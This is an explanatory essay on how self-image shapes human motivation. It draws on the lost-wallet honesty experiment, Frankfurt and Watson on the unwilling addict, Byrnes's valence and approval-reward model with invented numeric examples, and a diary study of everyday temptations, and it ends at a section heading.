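# How what a plan says about you affects whether you want it: self-image as a source of learned values

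## Judging a plan by what it says about you

People judge a plan by the results they expect and also by what it would show about them. Someone may turn down a cigarette partly to stop being a smoker, or vote because being a voter matters to them, even though one ballot will not decide the election. Psychologists and economists study such motives under the heading of self-image, meaning a person's beliefs about what kind of person they are. Researchers on learning also ask how a thought about oneself comes to seem good or bad, so that it can steer a choice. Some researchers now ask the same question about artificial agents.

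Suppose a stranger hands a hotel receptionist a wallet, says that somebody must have dropped it outside, and hurries off. Inside are some cash, a key and the owner's email address. The receptionist might write to the owner so that the owner gets the money and the key back. They might also care what the owner or the hotel manager would think. Or they might write because keeping the wallet would make them a thief in their own eyes. All of these reasons lead to the same email, so we can't tell from the email alone why the receptionist sent it.

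In *Civic honesty around the globe*, Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues (2019) staged this situation 17,303 times in 355 cities across 40 countries. Their assistants handed transparent card cases to staff at the counters of banks, museums, post offices, hotels and public offices. Some cases held no money and others held the local equivalent of $13.45. Within 100 days, 40% of recipients emailed the owner when the case held no money, and 51% did when it held money. In the United States, the United Kingdom and Poland, the researchers also tried $94.15, and the share who emailed rose from 46% with no money to 61% with $13.45 and 72% with $94.15.

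Fear of getting caught does not seem to explain this. The presence of other people, security cameras and differences between American states' lost-property laws did not meaningfully change the effect of the money. Nor were people returning the wallets but keeping the cash, since more than 98% of the money came back in the wallets that the team collected. These checks are stronger evidence against a worry about punishment than against a wish to be well thought of, because a receptionist can care about the owner's opinion even in a room without cameras.

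Concern for the owner clearly played a part. When the team left out the key, which is useful to the owner and useless to anyone else, reporting fell by 9.2 percentage points. But such concern does not easily explain why more cash led to more emails. Cohn and colleagues model the choice with four ingredients: the gain from keeping the wallet, the effort of contacting the owner, concern for the owner's welfare, and the cost of coming to see oneself as a thief, which they call theft aversion. A simplified version shows why they want the last one. Let the receptionist care about a dollar in the owner's pocket *a* times as much as about a dollar in their own, with *a* below 1. Each extra dollar in the wallet then adds 1 to the pull of keeping it and only *a* to the pull of returning it. If honesty nevertheless rises with the money, something else has to grow by more than 1 − *a* per dollar. (The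 step would fail for a receptionist who pictures the owner as desperately poor and cares more about the owner's dollar than their own.)

To test whether theft aversion could explain the pattern, the team asked people in national surveys to rate from 0 to 10 how much failing to return each wallet would feel like stealing. The ratings rose with the amount of money, while the presence of a key made no reliable difference. This fits the explanation, but the respondents were only imagining the wallets. The experiment is much stronger evidence for the odd relation between money and honesty than for the motive behind it.

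### Thoughts about things and thoughts about oneself

A person's social image is what others believe about what kind of person they are. It usually rises and falls with self-image, because acts that impress others tend to be acts the person can be proud of. The two can be separated only when nobody else will find out what the person does. Someone who still gives something up in that situation may be self-signalling, which means choosing an act partly for what they can infer from it about their own character.

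A person looking at a wallet may have neither kind of image in mind. They may think only of the banknotes, or of the owner standing outside a locked door. These are object-level thoughts, which are about a thing or an act and don't include the thinker as someone being looked at. If X is such a thought, S(X) is the self-reflective thought of oneself doing, having or wanting X. The notation comes from Steven Byrnes, who writes about the brain's learning algorithms and the safety of artificial intelligence. His account of motivation in *[Intuitive self-models] 8. Rooting Out Free Will Intuitions* starts from the claims that thoughts have valence and that some thoughts are self-reflective.

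Valence is how good (positive) or bad (negative) a thought seems when one has it. Byrnes's *[Valence series] 1. Introduction* (2023) describes it as a control signal. When the valence is positive, the thought stays and may turn into action; when it is negative, the brain drops the thought and looks for another. Because valence attaches to thoughts, an action has no single valence. In Byrnes's example, going to the gym is appealing when thought of as keeping a New Year's resolution, but not when thought of as spending an hour in a loud, cold, smelly room.

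People can want to do things they don't enjoy. Climbing the stairs to fetch a sweater isn't pleasant, but the thought "I'm getting a sweater" can have positive valence because it includes the expected warmth. A thought can also include a feared feeling. The receptionist may imagine being ashamed next week without being ashamed now, and that imagined shame can make the thought of keeping the wallet seem bad enough to drop.

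Byrnes grants that, on his definition, "people do things exactly when the thought of doing them has positive valence" should sound almost like a tautology. If someone did a thing they dreaded, something about it must have moved them, and he lists "the kind of person I want to be" among the candidates. Because any motive would show up as positive valence on this definition, the fact that a person acted is not evidence that self-image moved them. That claim needs evidence that self-image was the part of the thought that made it attractive.

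Other researchers share Byrnes's idea that people compare very different considerations on one scale. In *On Valence* (2023), the philosopher Peter Carruthers reviews the science of emotion and reports growing agreement that valence provides this scale for intuitive decisions, in people and in other animals. People imagine the alternatives, respond to each with feeling, and generally take the one with the highest overall valence, unless it conflicts with goals they already have. Carruthers prefers "common scale" to the more usual "common currency" because largely separate brain networks process positive and negative valence, even though the two can be traded off. On such a scale a receptionist can weigh ninety dollars against being a thief, two things that otherwise seem to have no unit in common.

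Carruthers is mainly concerned with a dispute about what valence is, and unlike Byrnes he does not separate it from pleasantness. On one theory, imperativism, valence is a command about one's present experience, either "more of this!" or "less of this!". If that is right and valence underlies all decisions, every decision aims at some experience for oneself. The receptionist would be returning the wallet to get rid of a nasty feeling. Carruthers argues instead that valence represents value. It reliably carries information about what is good or bad for the organism, and he thinks this information explains why valence has a role in choice and learning. The unpleasant thought of being a thief could then present the theft as bad, and the receptionist need not be returning the wallet to relieve the feeling.

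X and S(X) can also differ in sign. For example, the thought of the cash may be attractive while the thought of oneself wanting it is repellent. Wanting not to want the cash is a second-order desire, which is a desire about one's own desires. Self-reflective thoughts are a broader category, because S(X) can also be about doing or having something.

According to Byrnes (2024), in *[Intuitive self-models] 3. The Active Self*, the valence of S(X) largely determines which motives feel like one's own. When it is positive, people tend to call the motive a desire and see it as part of themselves (ego-syntonic). They experience other motives as urges that intrude from outside (ego-dystonic). Byrnes insists that this distinction is about how people picture their own minds. Both kinds of motive come from the same brain.

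He draws a related contrast between "I hate capitalism" and "capitalism is bad". The first sentence places the judgement in the speaker, while the second seems to describe capitalism. On his account, both come from a reaction in the speaker's brain, but in the second case the speaker experiences that reaction as a property of capitalism. If so, the reasons people give are a poor guide to whether self-image influenced them. A receptionist who was put off by the thought of being a thief may sincerely say that keeping other people's wallets is wrong, without mentioning themselves.

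### How a thought acquires its value

None of this explains why the thought "me, keeping a stranger's money" is unpleasant. One set of answers comes from reinforcement learning, the study of systems that learn from reward and punishment. Reward here is a signal, positive or negative, from which the system learns what to value. Byrnes (2025) explains in *Social drives 1* that a pleasant object such as cheese is not itself a reward in this sense, although eating it will probably trigger reward signals in a hungry mouse. He holds that inborn circuits produce these signals in response to pain, to food and, more speculatively, to other people. One of his proposals is Approval Reward, an innate reward triggered when people you like or admire seem pleased with you.

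A learned value is a lasting tendency to find something good or bad that came from reward and experience. The simplest textbook rule for acquiring one is

V ← V + α(r − V)

V is the learner's current value for a thought, r is the reward received, and α, the learning rate, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far a single experience moves the value. The term in brackets is the prediction error, the reward received minus the reward expected. If V is 0.2, r is 1 and α is 0.1, the error is 0.8 and V rises by a tenth of that, to 0.28. Carruthers likewise says that an outcome that feels better than expected raises the value attached to outcomes of its kind, and a disappointing one lowers it. He adds that the learner need not be conscious of the stimulus for this to happen.

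The rule leaves open which thought V belongs to. Many thoughts may be active around the time a reward arrives, and credit assignment is the problem of deciding which of them get the credit. Byrnes defines a desire as a learned concept that was active immediately before a reward and has therefore come to seem good in itself. For example, a child might hand in a lost purse, then an umbrella, then a glove, and each time be praised by their parents for being such an honest child. Suppose each round of praise is a reward of 1, with the same learning rate of 0.1 and all values starting at zero. The thought of the purse was active once and ends at 0.1. The thought of being an honest child was active all three times and goes from 0.1 to 0.19 to 0.271. The child has begun to value a description of themselves, which can also apply when they return something they have never been praised for returning.

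By the same arithmetic, values of this kind should fade when the praise stops. With a reward of 0, a value of 0.28 shrinks by a tenth on each occasion and falls to about 0.10 after ten. Byrnes accepts the general point that the brain unlearns a desire if it stops predicting reward. Yet many adults stay honest when nobody is there to praise them.

His answer is that people can get a reward just by thinking. Someone who realises an hour later that a puzzling remark was a compliment gets the reward at that moment, even if they are alone. He uses the example of a spider to explain why a brain might work like this. If only the sight of the spider triggered a negative signal, people could end the signal by closing their eyes, and they would soon learn to treat a nearby spider as harmless when they couldn't see it. So the signal has to continue when a person no longer sees the spider but still believes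 it is there. In the same way, imagining approval could still reward the honest child, now grown up, for the thought of being honest. This account is coherent, but the brain circuits it relies on are a hypothesis, and it needs testing against how people behave.

### Planning with thoughts instead of outcomes

A planner that values only outcomes predicts where each plan will lead and scores the result, so how it describes the plan doesn't affect the score. A planner that values thoughts still responds to results, since a thought can include them, as in the sweater example. But its judgment depends on which thought comes up, and it may abandon a plan at the first unpleasant description without working out the consequences.

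Some invented numbers show the difference. Suppose the thought of the cash has a valence of +3 and the thought of the owner's trouble −2. Adding them is a simplification, but it gives keeping the wallet a total of +1, so a receptionist who considers nothing else will keep it. If a receptionist also thinks "I would be stealing", at −4, the total is −3 and they return the wallet. With more money in the wallet, the valences might be +5 for the cash, −3 for the owner's trouble and −8 for the thought of stealing. The total then rises to +2 for the receptionist who considers only results, who is now keener to keep the wallet. It falls to −6 for the one who also thinks about stealing, who is now more inclined to return it, and this is the pattern that the field experiment found.

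An outcome planner could include "being a thief" in its list of outcomes, and for a receptionist who always thinks of it, the two planners would then choose alike. They differ when the receptionist can avoid the thought. Someone who finds a way not to see the act as theft avoids the −4, even though the same things happen to the wallet, the money and the owner.

People seem to expect one another to be outcome planners. Cohn and colleagues asked 299 Americans to predict the reporting rates in the United States, with a cash bonus for accuracy. On average they guessed 73% for the empty wallet, 65% for the one with $13.45 and 55% for the one with $94.15, but the actual rates rose with the amount of money. In further answers, the Americans gave little weight to theft aversion. The 279 leading academic economists who were also asked did somewhat better, guessing 69%, 69% and 66%, but they did not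 predict the rise either.

When self-image may be affecting a choice, it helps to ask three questions. The first is whether the person values the result, other people's opinion, or a description of themselves. The second is how they came to value it, including what the rewards were and which thoughts got credit for them. The third is what happens when they reflect on that value. A receptionist who learns that their honesty began with a parent's praise might be untroubled and stay honest, or might start to wonder why the thought of being a thief should matter so much. A value is reflectively stable if its owner would keep it after examining it and being able to change it. The wallet experiment helps answer the first question, but not the other two, because it recorded only one decision from each recipient.

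## The smoker trying to quit: a desire at odds with the thought of having it

People who are trying to give up smoking can want a cigarette and also want to stop wanting it. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt built a theory of free will around conflicts like this. In "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971; reprinted in Gary Watson's *Free Will*, 1982), he imagines three people with the same drug addiction. None of them can resist the craving, so all three take the drug. The unwilling addict hates his addiction and tries everything he can think of to beat it. The willing addict is delighted to be addicted and would try to bring the craving back if it began to fade. The third, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, may want both to take the drug and to refrain, but he doesn't care which desire he acts on.

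Frankfurt describes the difference with a hierarchy, in which second-order desires are about first-order ones, such as wanting to take the drug. He calls the first-order desire that actually moves a person to act the person's "will". A second-order volition is the desire for a particular first-order desire to be one's will. Some second-order desires are not volitions. A doctor who treats addicts, for example, might want to crave the drug to understand the patients better, but still want never to take it.

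According to Frankfurt, second-order volitions make someone a person. Intelligence isn't enough, because a wanton can reason well about how to get the drug without ever asking whether he wants the craving to move him.

On this theory, the unwilling addict makes his wish to refrain "more truly his own" and withdraws from the craving. He can then sensibly say that a force other than his own makes him take the drug, even though the craving is in his own head. The willing addict would take the drug whatever he thought of it, but Frankfurt holds that he takes it freely and may be morally responsible for doing so. Sripada (2017), in *Frankfurt's Unwilling and Willing Addicts*, points out that both addicts lack control over what they do and differ only in whether the act expresses who they are. This makes the pair useful to philosophers for separating theories that tie responsibility to control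 from theories that tie it to self-expression.

### Watson's objection

Frankfurt takes the wish to be rid of the craving as the addict's real position. In "Free Agency" (1975), Watson objected that this wish is only one more desire, and that being about another desire gives it no special authority. An addict who has the wish but doesn't care whether it has any effect is as indifferent about his second-order desires as Frankfurt's "wanton" is about his cravings. A third-order desire to be moved by the second-order one would not help, because he could be indifferent to that as well.

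Frankfurt anticipated the regress and answered it in his 1971 essay. He writes that only common sense and perhaps "a saving fatigue" keep people from forming desires of ever higher orders. But the series can also end without being arbitrary. When someone identifies decisively with a first-order desire, the commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders. Suppose a man wants without reservation to be moved by the desire to concentrate on his work. If asked whether he wants to want this, he can answer that the question does not arise, because in committing himself he has already decided that there is nothing further to ask.

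This is a fair description of being wholehearted. It seems weaker as an answer to Watson, because it relies on the idea of identifying with a desire, which the hierarchy was meant to explain. Watson concludes instead that a higher-order desire matters only because the person already identifies with it. Frankfurt returned to the problem in a later essay, "Identification and Externality".

Watson distinguishes desiring from valuing. A squash player who is losing badly may have an urge to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet. He sees nothing good in doing so, not even a small good that other things outweigh. For Watson, a person's values are the principles and ends that they would set out, when calm and not deceiving themselves, as making up a good and defensible life. A person can value and desire the same thing, such as dinner, but the two differ in where the wanting comes from.

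According to Watson, guilt about a desire does not always reflect a person's values. Someone raised to think divorce is wicked may feel guilty about leaving a marriage while seeing no good reason to stay in it, and that guilt is then as alien to their values as any craving. A smoker's disgust at the thought of smoking could likewise express their view of a good life, or it could be left over from their upbringing.

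### Adding a thought about oneself to the sum

Byrnes asks what happens in the brain of someone who is torn in this way, leaving aside which desire has authority. On his account, a deliberate action A, such as stepping into a cold shower, usually begins with the self-reflective thought S(A), "me, taking a cold shower". If S(A) has positive valence, the thought stays and raises the valence of A. The thought of A itself, including the cold water, follows a fraction of a second later. If the valence of that thought is now positive overall, the person steps in. People experience the first thought as an intention and the second as carrying it out.

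The appeal of a self-image may be too weak to make someone follow through. Byrnes gives the example of someone who meant to take an ice-cold shower but couldn't do it when they got there. They liked the thought of being a person who takes cold showers, but their dislike of the thought of the water was stronger.

A small formula makes the possibilities easier to see. It is only an illustration, since Byrnes gives no equation and the numbers are invented:

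total = v(X) + w · v(S(X))

Here v(X) is the valence of the object-level thought, v(S(X)) is the valence of the self-reflective one, and w, between 0 and 1, is how much attention the person is paying to themselves. The person acts if the total is positive. Suppose a cigarette is worth +3 to a smoker who is trying to quit, and the thought of themselves smoking is worth −4. The total is +3 at w = 0 and +1 at w = 0.5, so they smoke in both cases. It falls below zero only when w exceeds 0.75. For the shower, suppose the water is worth −6 and the flattering thought +4. The total is −2 even at w = 1, so this person doesn't get in at any value of w.

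Whenever the act attracts and the thought of oneself doing it repels, the tipping point is v(X) divided by the size of v(S(X)). If a stressful day raises the cigarette from +3 to +5, the tipping point becomes 1.25, which w cannot reach. The smoker then lights up fully aware of what they are doing and hating it, roughly like Frankfurt's unwilling addict. The willing addict has a positive v(S(X)), which changes how he feels about taking the drug but not whether he takes it. Frankfurt says that a wanton's lack of concern comes either from being unable to reflect, which in the formula would be a w stuck at zero, or from indifference to evaluating his own desires, which would be a v(S(X)) of zero.

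The formula doesn't fit perfectly, because it has a single S(X) and Frankfurt's doctor needs two. "Me, craving the drug" appeals to the doctor, but "me, taking the drug" does not. Watching one's own thoughts also can't show that S(A) causes A. If some earlier event in the brain produced both, they would still come to mind in that order, and the first would only seem to bring about the second.

### The cigarette at the bottom of the bag

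According to the formula, a smoker who wants to quit is most at risk of lapsing when w is near zero. Such a lapse can still involve planning. In an example from Byrnes, the smoker remembers that there is a cigarette at the bottom of their father's bag. It occurs to them that they could take everything out, get the cigarette and put everything back, and they do so. Afterwards they might say that they did it unthinkingly, but "unreflectively" would be more accurate, because they made a plan that had several steps and drew on knowledge of the world, without ever having the thought "me, smoking again".

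Byrnes thinks plans of this kind have to stay fairly quick and simple, and explains why in *[Intuitive self-models] 8. Rooting Out Free Will Intuitions*. Any thought with positive valence sets off a search for ways to make it come true. The more ambitious plans target the planner's own mind as well as the outside world. For example, someone who wants to get out of bed may promise themselves a coffee at the station if they arrive early enough. A smoker could in principle plan against their own resolution in the same way, reasoning that their commitment to quit is an obstacle and would give out if they drove to a friend's house full of smoke and cigarettes. But it is hard to make that plan without thinking of oneself as a smoker about to give in. That thought is unpleasant, so the plan starts to look bad and the search for a cigarette may stop altogether.

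If this is right, the wish to quit has an advantage over the craving. The smoker can use everything they know about their own weaknesses when planning to quit, but can plan to satisfy the craving only as far as they can without noticing that they are doing so.

It also suggests why people mostly report wanting the things they approve of wanting. Byrnes compares this to the light in a refrigerator, which is on whenever anyone opens the door to check. Noticing that you want something brings S(X) to mind. If S(X) is pleasant, the wanting continues and you can observe it, but if S(X) is unpleasant, the wanting tends to fade as you look. A smoker who asks themselves what they want will therefore find the wish to quit much more easily than the craving, even if the craving has been driving their behavior for the last five minutes.

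People then disown the craving through a kind of inference. They notice that they do a lot of planning aimed at quitting and conclude that they want to quit. When they smoke anyway, they blame an urge that got in the way. Byrnes contrasts "I become angry sometimes" with "I am beset by anger sometimes", which implies that the speaker has been trying not to be angry. He used to think that people disown bad motives because it is comforting to do so. He now thinks that they are mostly reading the evidence honestly, which better fits the case of a tired person who says "screw being my best self" and goes to bed, owning a motive that reflects badly on them.

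The weak point is the claim that disowned urges can't support long plans. Some people who hate their addiction presumably spend a whole day arranging a secret supply. Byrnes says that someone who makes up clever excuses to stay in bed evidently wanted to stay there, at least in that moment. He could likewise say that the secretive addict wanted the drug while planning, and disowned the urge before and after. That may be true, but if elaborate planning is itself the proof that S(X) was positive, no example of it could count against the theory. A test would have to measure how the addict felt about themselves during the planning, independently of how good the plan was.

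### Willpower as holding a thought in place

Byrnes describes willpower as a simple trick with attention, whereas people usually picture it as a force that the self applies against an urge. Someone lying in bed who wants to get up can keep the thought "me, getting up" in mind, so that they don't think about the soft pillow. The trick works only for a goal that the person likes seeing themselves pursue. Someone who is trying to quit can't use it to make themselves smoke, because they would have to keep in mind the thought of themselves smoking, which puts them off.

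Concentrating on the thought of oneself getting up doesn't always work. Byrnes suggests that this is because controlling one's attention is itself unpleasant, and more so the more firmly one does it. An extra term in the formula, −k·w, represents this, where k is how unpleasant it is to concentrate that day. (This assumes that the person has to hold all of the attention in place deliberately.) If leaving the pillow is −2, the thought of oneself getting up is +4, and k is 1, the total is −2 + 3w, and the person gets up once w passes two thirds. With k at 2.5, the total is −2 + 1.5w, which stays negative even at full attention. So the same person can get up on one morning and fail to on another because concentrating is more unpleasant that day.

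Byrnes doubts that brains have an inborn drive against blocking out stray thoughts in order to save energy, since the whole brain runs on about 20 watts and running can take 800. He guesses that the drive exists because stray thoughts are often useful. This hypothesis is plausible, but as far as he knows, nobody has tried to measure such a drive.

### A week of temptations in Würzburg

*Everyday Temptations* (Hofmann, Baumeister and colleagues, 2012) measured how often people's desires conflict with their goals in daily life. For a week, 208 people in and around the German city of Würzburg carried pocket computers that beeped seven times a day at unpredictable moments. Most were students, and the average age was 25. The data of three participants were lost to technical problems. At each beep, participants reported whether they had a desire or had had one in the past half hour. If so, they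 said what it was for, rated its strength from 0 to 7, and reported whether they had tried to resist it and whether they had acted on it. They also rated from 0 to 4 how much it conflicted with their personal goals. For a random 60% of the desires, they answered further questions about where they were, who was with them and whether they had been drinking.

The participants answered 92% of the beeps and reported 7,827 desires. Half the time, they had a desire at the moment of the beep. Food accounted for 28% of the desires, sleep for 10% and tobacco for just under 5%, or about 375 reports of wanting to smoke. The average strength was 4.1, and participants rated 6% of the desires as irresistible. According to the summary in In-Mind's *Yielding to temptation*, about a third of desires conflicted with other goals, so most did not, but conflicts like the smoker's were common. People failed to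 hold the desire back in about one conflict in six. *Self-control in daily life* reports that people tried to resist about 42% of the time.

The strength of a desire was a poor guide to what people did about it. In a companion paper on the same week, Hofmann, Vohs and Baumeister (2012), in *What People Desire, Feel Conflicted About, and Try to Resist*, broke the results down by type of desire:

| Desire | Reports | Strength (0–7) | Conflict (0–4) | Tried to resist | Gave in despite resisting |
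|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eating | 2,203 | 4.03 | 0.84 | 44% | 22% |
| Sleep | 812 | 4.54 | 1.69 | 61% | 15% |

Participants wanted sleep more strongly than food, yet they resisted it more often and gave in less. Desire strength alone can't explain that, but a second quantity opposing the desire can. That quantity need not be S(X). Someone may stay awake in a meeting because they are thinking about their reputation or the work, or because there is nowhere to lie down. Participants reported conflicts between their desires and their goals, but nobody asked them how it felt to think of themselves as a person who wanted a nap or a cigarette. A smoker worried only about their lungs would therefore have given the same answers as one ashamed of smoking.

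The effects of company are a little more relevant to the question. Hofmann and colleagues expected other people's presence to make participants more aware of themselves and their standards, and so more likely to resist, which would be a rise in w in the formula. They expected the opposite when the other people were already doing the tempting thing. The British Psychological Society reports that participants in that situation resisted less and were more likely to give in. Chicago Booth's *Desire Dilemmas* suggests that seeing others indulge may give people a justification or remind them how enjoyable the thing is. A justification would make v(S(X)) less negative, while a reminder would raise v(X). Both would make the smoker more likely to smoke, and the data can't show which explanation is correct.

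In the simplest version of the model, a bad thought about oneself just lowers the total, so conflict should stop people from acting even when they make no effort to resist. But Hofmann and colleagues found that conflict affected behaviour only through attempts to resist. Byrnes could reply that "I resisted" is how people describe an occasion on which S(X) won. People may also have failed to report cravings that vanished as soon as they noticed them. Participants rated conflict last, after saying whether they had resisted and whether they had given in, so some may have inferred the conflict from what they had just done.

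The beeper interrupts people to ask what they want. If Byrnes is right, the question itself should bring S(X) to mind and weaken the desires people would rather not have. The method should then undercount impulsive desires, except when people remember them from the half hour before the beep. The study therefore can't test the part of the theory about unreflective planning, because people report their desires only after being prompted to look for them.

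People known for their self-control don't seem to be exceptionally good at holding a thought in place either. Wenzel et al. (2026), in *Beyond Resistance*, take the 2012 findings to suggest that such people aren't necessarily better at resisting in the moment, and add that they report fewer conflicts between desires and goals. In terms of the formula, they seldom need a high w because v(X) and v(S(X)) seldom conflict. They may have arranged their lives to avoid such conflicts, perhaps by not keeping cigarettes in the house.

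### What would make the wish to quit the smoker's own

Watson objected that a second-order desire is just another desire. Byrnes's account partly answers this. If it is correct, the smoker's attitude to their own craving determines which goals they can pursue with full knowledge of themselves, which the craving itself can't do. This difference would explain why the wish to quit feels like "me" and the craving feels like an intruder.

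This account would also explain how the regress stops in practice. When asked whether they want to want to quit, the smoker has a further thought about themselves, and that thought has a valence too. The series ends when no new thought comes up or when none of them changes the total. Frankfurt suggested, half in jest, that a "saving fatigue" ends the regress, and on this account something like it does.

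This account doesn't address the question of authority. Watson raises the case of the citizens of *Brave New World*, Aldous Huxley's novel about a state that conditions people from birth to like the lives it assigns them. They enjoy both what they do and being people who do it. By Byrnes's criterion, their desires would feel entirely their own, but one can still doubt that they are. Watson admits that his own theory has the same problem, because conditioning could also shape what a person calls good when calm. Byrnes traces much of the valence of S(X) to other people's approval, so the worry applies to ordinary life too.

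The person who feels guilty about divorce raises the same difficulty on a smaller scale. The thought "me, leaving my marriage" has negative valence for them, and "me, still doing what my parents drilled into me" may too. The model predicts that whichever thought comes up more often, or hurts more, will determine their choice, but it gives no basis for judging which one should. Watson would have the person judge calmly what is worth doing, and their answer might change as they went on thinking.

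Byrnes would probably not see this as a gap. He thinks nothing in the brain corresponds to the self that people picture as owning their desires. If he is right, there is no further fact about whether the craving or the wish to quit is really the smoker's. Frankfurt and Watson need such a fact because, for them, it settles whether the smoker acts freely. The model therefore replaces Watson's question with the question of how the thought of oneself smoking came to be unpleasant, which experiments could answer. It leaves open why the smoker should act on that feeling.

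## Reading or walking: how other people's approval decides which desires feel like one's own

Byrnes traces the feeling that a desire is one's own largely to other people. He imagines someone who enjoys both reading in bed and walking alone outside. If their friends love solitary walks and find reading embarrassing, this person will probably come to see walking as what they really want and reading as a weakness. After an evening with a novel, they might complain that their legs were sore and that they can't keep away from the stupid book. If their friends instead admired well-read people and thought it sad to walk alone, the same person would probably blame restlessness for keeping them from reading.

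Both pastimes are as enjoyable as before, and the person may spend their evenings the same way. Only the friends' opinions differ. On Byrnes's account, those opinions largely determine which desire the person endorses and which they disown. He says they also determine what the person would use willpower for, and which desire they would strengthen if a drug or therapy could do it. The example is invented, so it illustrates the claim but is not evidence for it.

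### Why approval might be rewarding

Byrnes's explanation starts with Approval Reward, the innate reward he thinks people get when someone they like or admire seems pleased with them. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), he sketches a brain circuit that could produce it. A child has to learn what a compliment is, and the brain stores such knowledge as patterns that its older, inborn parts can't interpret. Yet finding out that someone thinks well of you must somehow trigger an inborn response.

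Byrnes proposes that the brain has inborn detectors for simple signs of another person, such as a face, a voice or eye contact. When one of them responds, attention turns to that person and, for a fraction of a second, away from one's own bodily feelings. The brain has already learned to recognise the pattern of its own pleasure. If the thought of the other person calls up that pattern at this moment, the brain attributes the pleasure to them.

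The size of the reward then depends on whether the other person seems to be a friend or an enemy, and on how important the encounter feels. A formula can stand in for the circuit:

reward = f · a · p

Here p is how pleased the other person seems, with negative values for displeasure. The factor f is positive for a friend and negative for an enemy, so an enemy's pleasure is unpleasant to see. The factor a is arousal, a brief jump in alertness that marks an encounter as important. Byrnes gives no equation, but he describes arousal as scaling the response and enmity as reversing it. Suppose a neighbour and a boss are both friendly (f = 1) and look equally pleased (p = 0.5). If meeting the boss raises a to 1 and meeting the neighbour raises it only to 0.2, the boss's pleasure is worth 0.5 and the neighbour's 0.1.

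As described so far, the circuit would only make people want their friends to be happy. Byrnes thinks it also makes them want to be liked, because it is most active when someone makes eye contact with you or says hello, and at those moments the other person is usually thinking about you. Much of the pleasure the circuit picks up is therefore pleasure about you.

He originally wrote in *[Valence series] 4. Valence & Liking / Admiring* that people want to be admired by those they admire. He now thinks that whose approval counts depends on arousal, so the approval of a boss you only mildly like can still matter a great deal. His nine-year-old, for example, constantly tried to impress his parents but hardly cared about impressing a four-year-old who idolised him. Similarly, 13-year-olds copy 17-year-olds and ignore the tastes of 40-year-olds.

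Nobody has observed this circuit. Byrnes doesn't know where the cells that register friends and enemies are, but guesses they are in the hypothalamus, a small region deep in the brain. He calls this part of his work speculative and "oversimplified at best". Testing it would be hard, because researchers have very little data on the human hypothalamus, and rodents, which are easier to study, may not care about being admired. But the rest of his account depends only on approval being rewarding and imagined approval being rewarding too, though less so.

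### From an imagined smile to an endorsed desire

Suppose a friend smiles when the person mentions a long walk, and the smile gives the person a reward of 1. The person's brain learns to expect such reactions, and the expectation can trigger a weaker reward even when the friend isn't there. On the next walk, imagining the friend's smile might give a reward of 0.1.

Byrnes offers a possible explanation for why this weaker reward might persist even though no real smile follows the imagined one. He suggests that some of the brain's predictors learn only while a person is paying attention to what is in front of them. When the person is daydreaming, these predictors still produce an output but hardly change. If the predictor of approval works the same way, imagining a smile a hundred times does little to weaken it, and an occasional real smile is enough to keep it accurate.

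The imagined smile then has to become attached to the right thought. According to *[Intuitive self-models] 8. Rooting Out Free Will Intuitions*, the way people picture their own minds affects their motives by linking some ideas to others. A walker who is thinking about the path has no particular reason to think of the friend. The self-reflective thought "me, out walking alone" is much more likely to bring up the friend's smile, because thinking about oneself readily brings other people's opinions to mind. (Byrnes allows that this link may be stronger in some people than in others.)

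Because the reward arrives just after the self-reflective thought, that thought gets the credit. The learning rule from the first section, V ← V + α(r − V), shows how its value grows. Take an imagined reward r of 0.1, a learning rate α of 0.2 and a starting value of zero. The value of "me, out walking alone" rises to 0.02 the first time, 0.036 the second and 0.049 the third. After n repetitions it is

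V = 0.1 × (1 − 0.8ⁿ)

which gives about 0.09 after ten. If the person imagines the friend wincing at the thought of them reading in bed, with a reward of −0.1, then "me, reading in bed" reaches about −0.09 in the same number of steps.

The walk now has a positive S(X) and the book a negative one, so walking becomes an endorsed desire and reading a disowned urge.

These values are small, but a small value can be enough, because its sign determines whether a desire feels like one's own. Suppose the book itself is worth 0.5 to the person that evening and the walk 0.3. Adding the self-reflective values in full gives 0.41 for reading and 0.39 for walking, so the person reads and afterwards regrets missing the walk they "really" wanted. Other people's approval has changed which desire the person identifies with, but not what they do.

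However, approval seems to have a limited effect, even with the same numbers. Byrnes says that S(X) also takes on some of the appeal of X itself, since "me, reading in bed" brings to mind the soft pillow as well as the friend's face. If a fifth of the book's 0.5 carries over, it adds 0.1, which outweighs the −0.09. The person would then be content to be a reader even if their friends disapproved. Byrnes accordingly says that social approval has a disproportionate influence on which desires people see as their own, but not that it is the only influence. On these figures, slight imagined disapproval would make people disown mild pleasures but not strong ones.

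### Pride, ten thousand times a day

Byrnes says that when people reward themselves by imagining approval, the feeling is sometimes pride. Someone whose friends like baggy jeans feels a little proud when wearing them, because they briefly imagine their friends looking on. They may feel the same pride when they make fun of a stranger in skinny jeans, and may tell their friends about it later to get real approval as well.

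Byrnes calls this habit an addiction that nearly everyone has. He writes that he wouldn't be surprised if a typical person turned their attention to how they look from the outside "10,000 moments a day", or about once every six seconds of a 16-hour waking day. The figure is a guess, and asking people couldn't confirm it, since he also thinks they often fail to notice these moments.

His best evidence comes from his own experience. When someone whose opinion matters to him compliments one of his blog posts, he feels a strong urge to reread it immediately, which is a waste of time. He eventually concluded that as he rereads each paragraph, he imagines the other person reading and liking it. This explanation is believable, but he may also be rereading to find out what was good about the post, and introspection is a poor way to tell the two motives apart.

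Under the learning rule, an imagined reward of 0.1 can never raise a value above 0.1, even after thousands of repetitions, but it can keep a higher value from fading to zero. Suppose a real compliment worth 1 raises the value of "me, out walking alone" from zero to 0.2. Ten later occasions with no reward bring it down to about 0.02, while ten with an imagined smile leave it at about 0.11. The self-image would therefore get most of its value from real approval and keep some of it between compliments through imagined approval.

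The reward depends on how the other person seems to feel, which may differ from how they actually feel. Byrnes describes an eight-year-old who begs Byrnes to watch him beat the boss in a video game. Byrnes says he doesn't care, watches, and says again that he doesn't care, and the boy beams and thanks him. The boy finds the game thrilling and assumes everyone else does too. The person ashamed of reading in bed could be making a similar mistake about friends who have never thought about it.

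People can also escape disapproval without changing what they like. They can avoid the subject, come to see the critics as unimportant or hostile, or drift away and find friends who share their interests. This makes the account harder to test. If a survey found that people's endorsed desires matched their friends' opinions, the friends could have shaped the desires, or people could have chosen friends who approved of those desires.

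### Smith and Cooley

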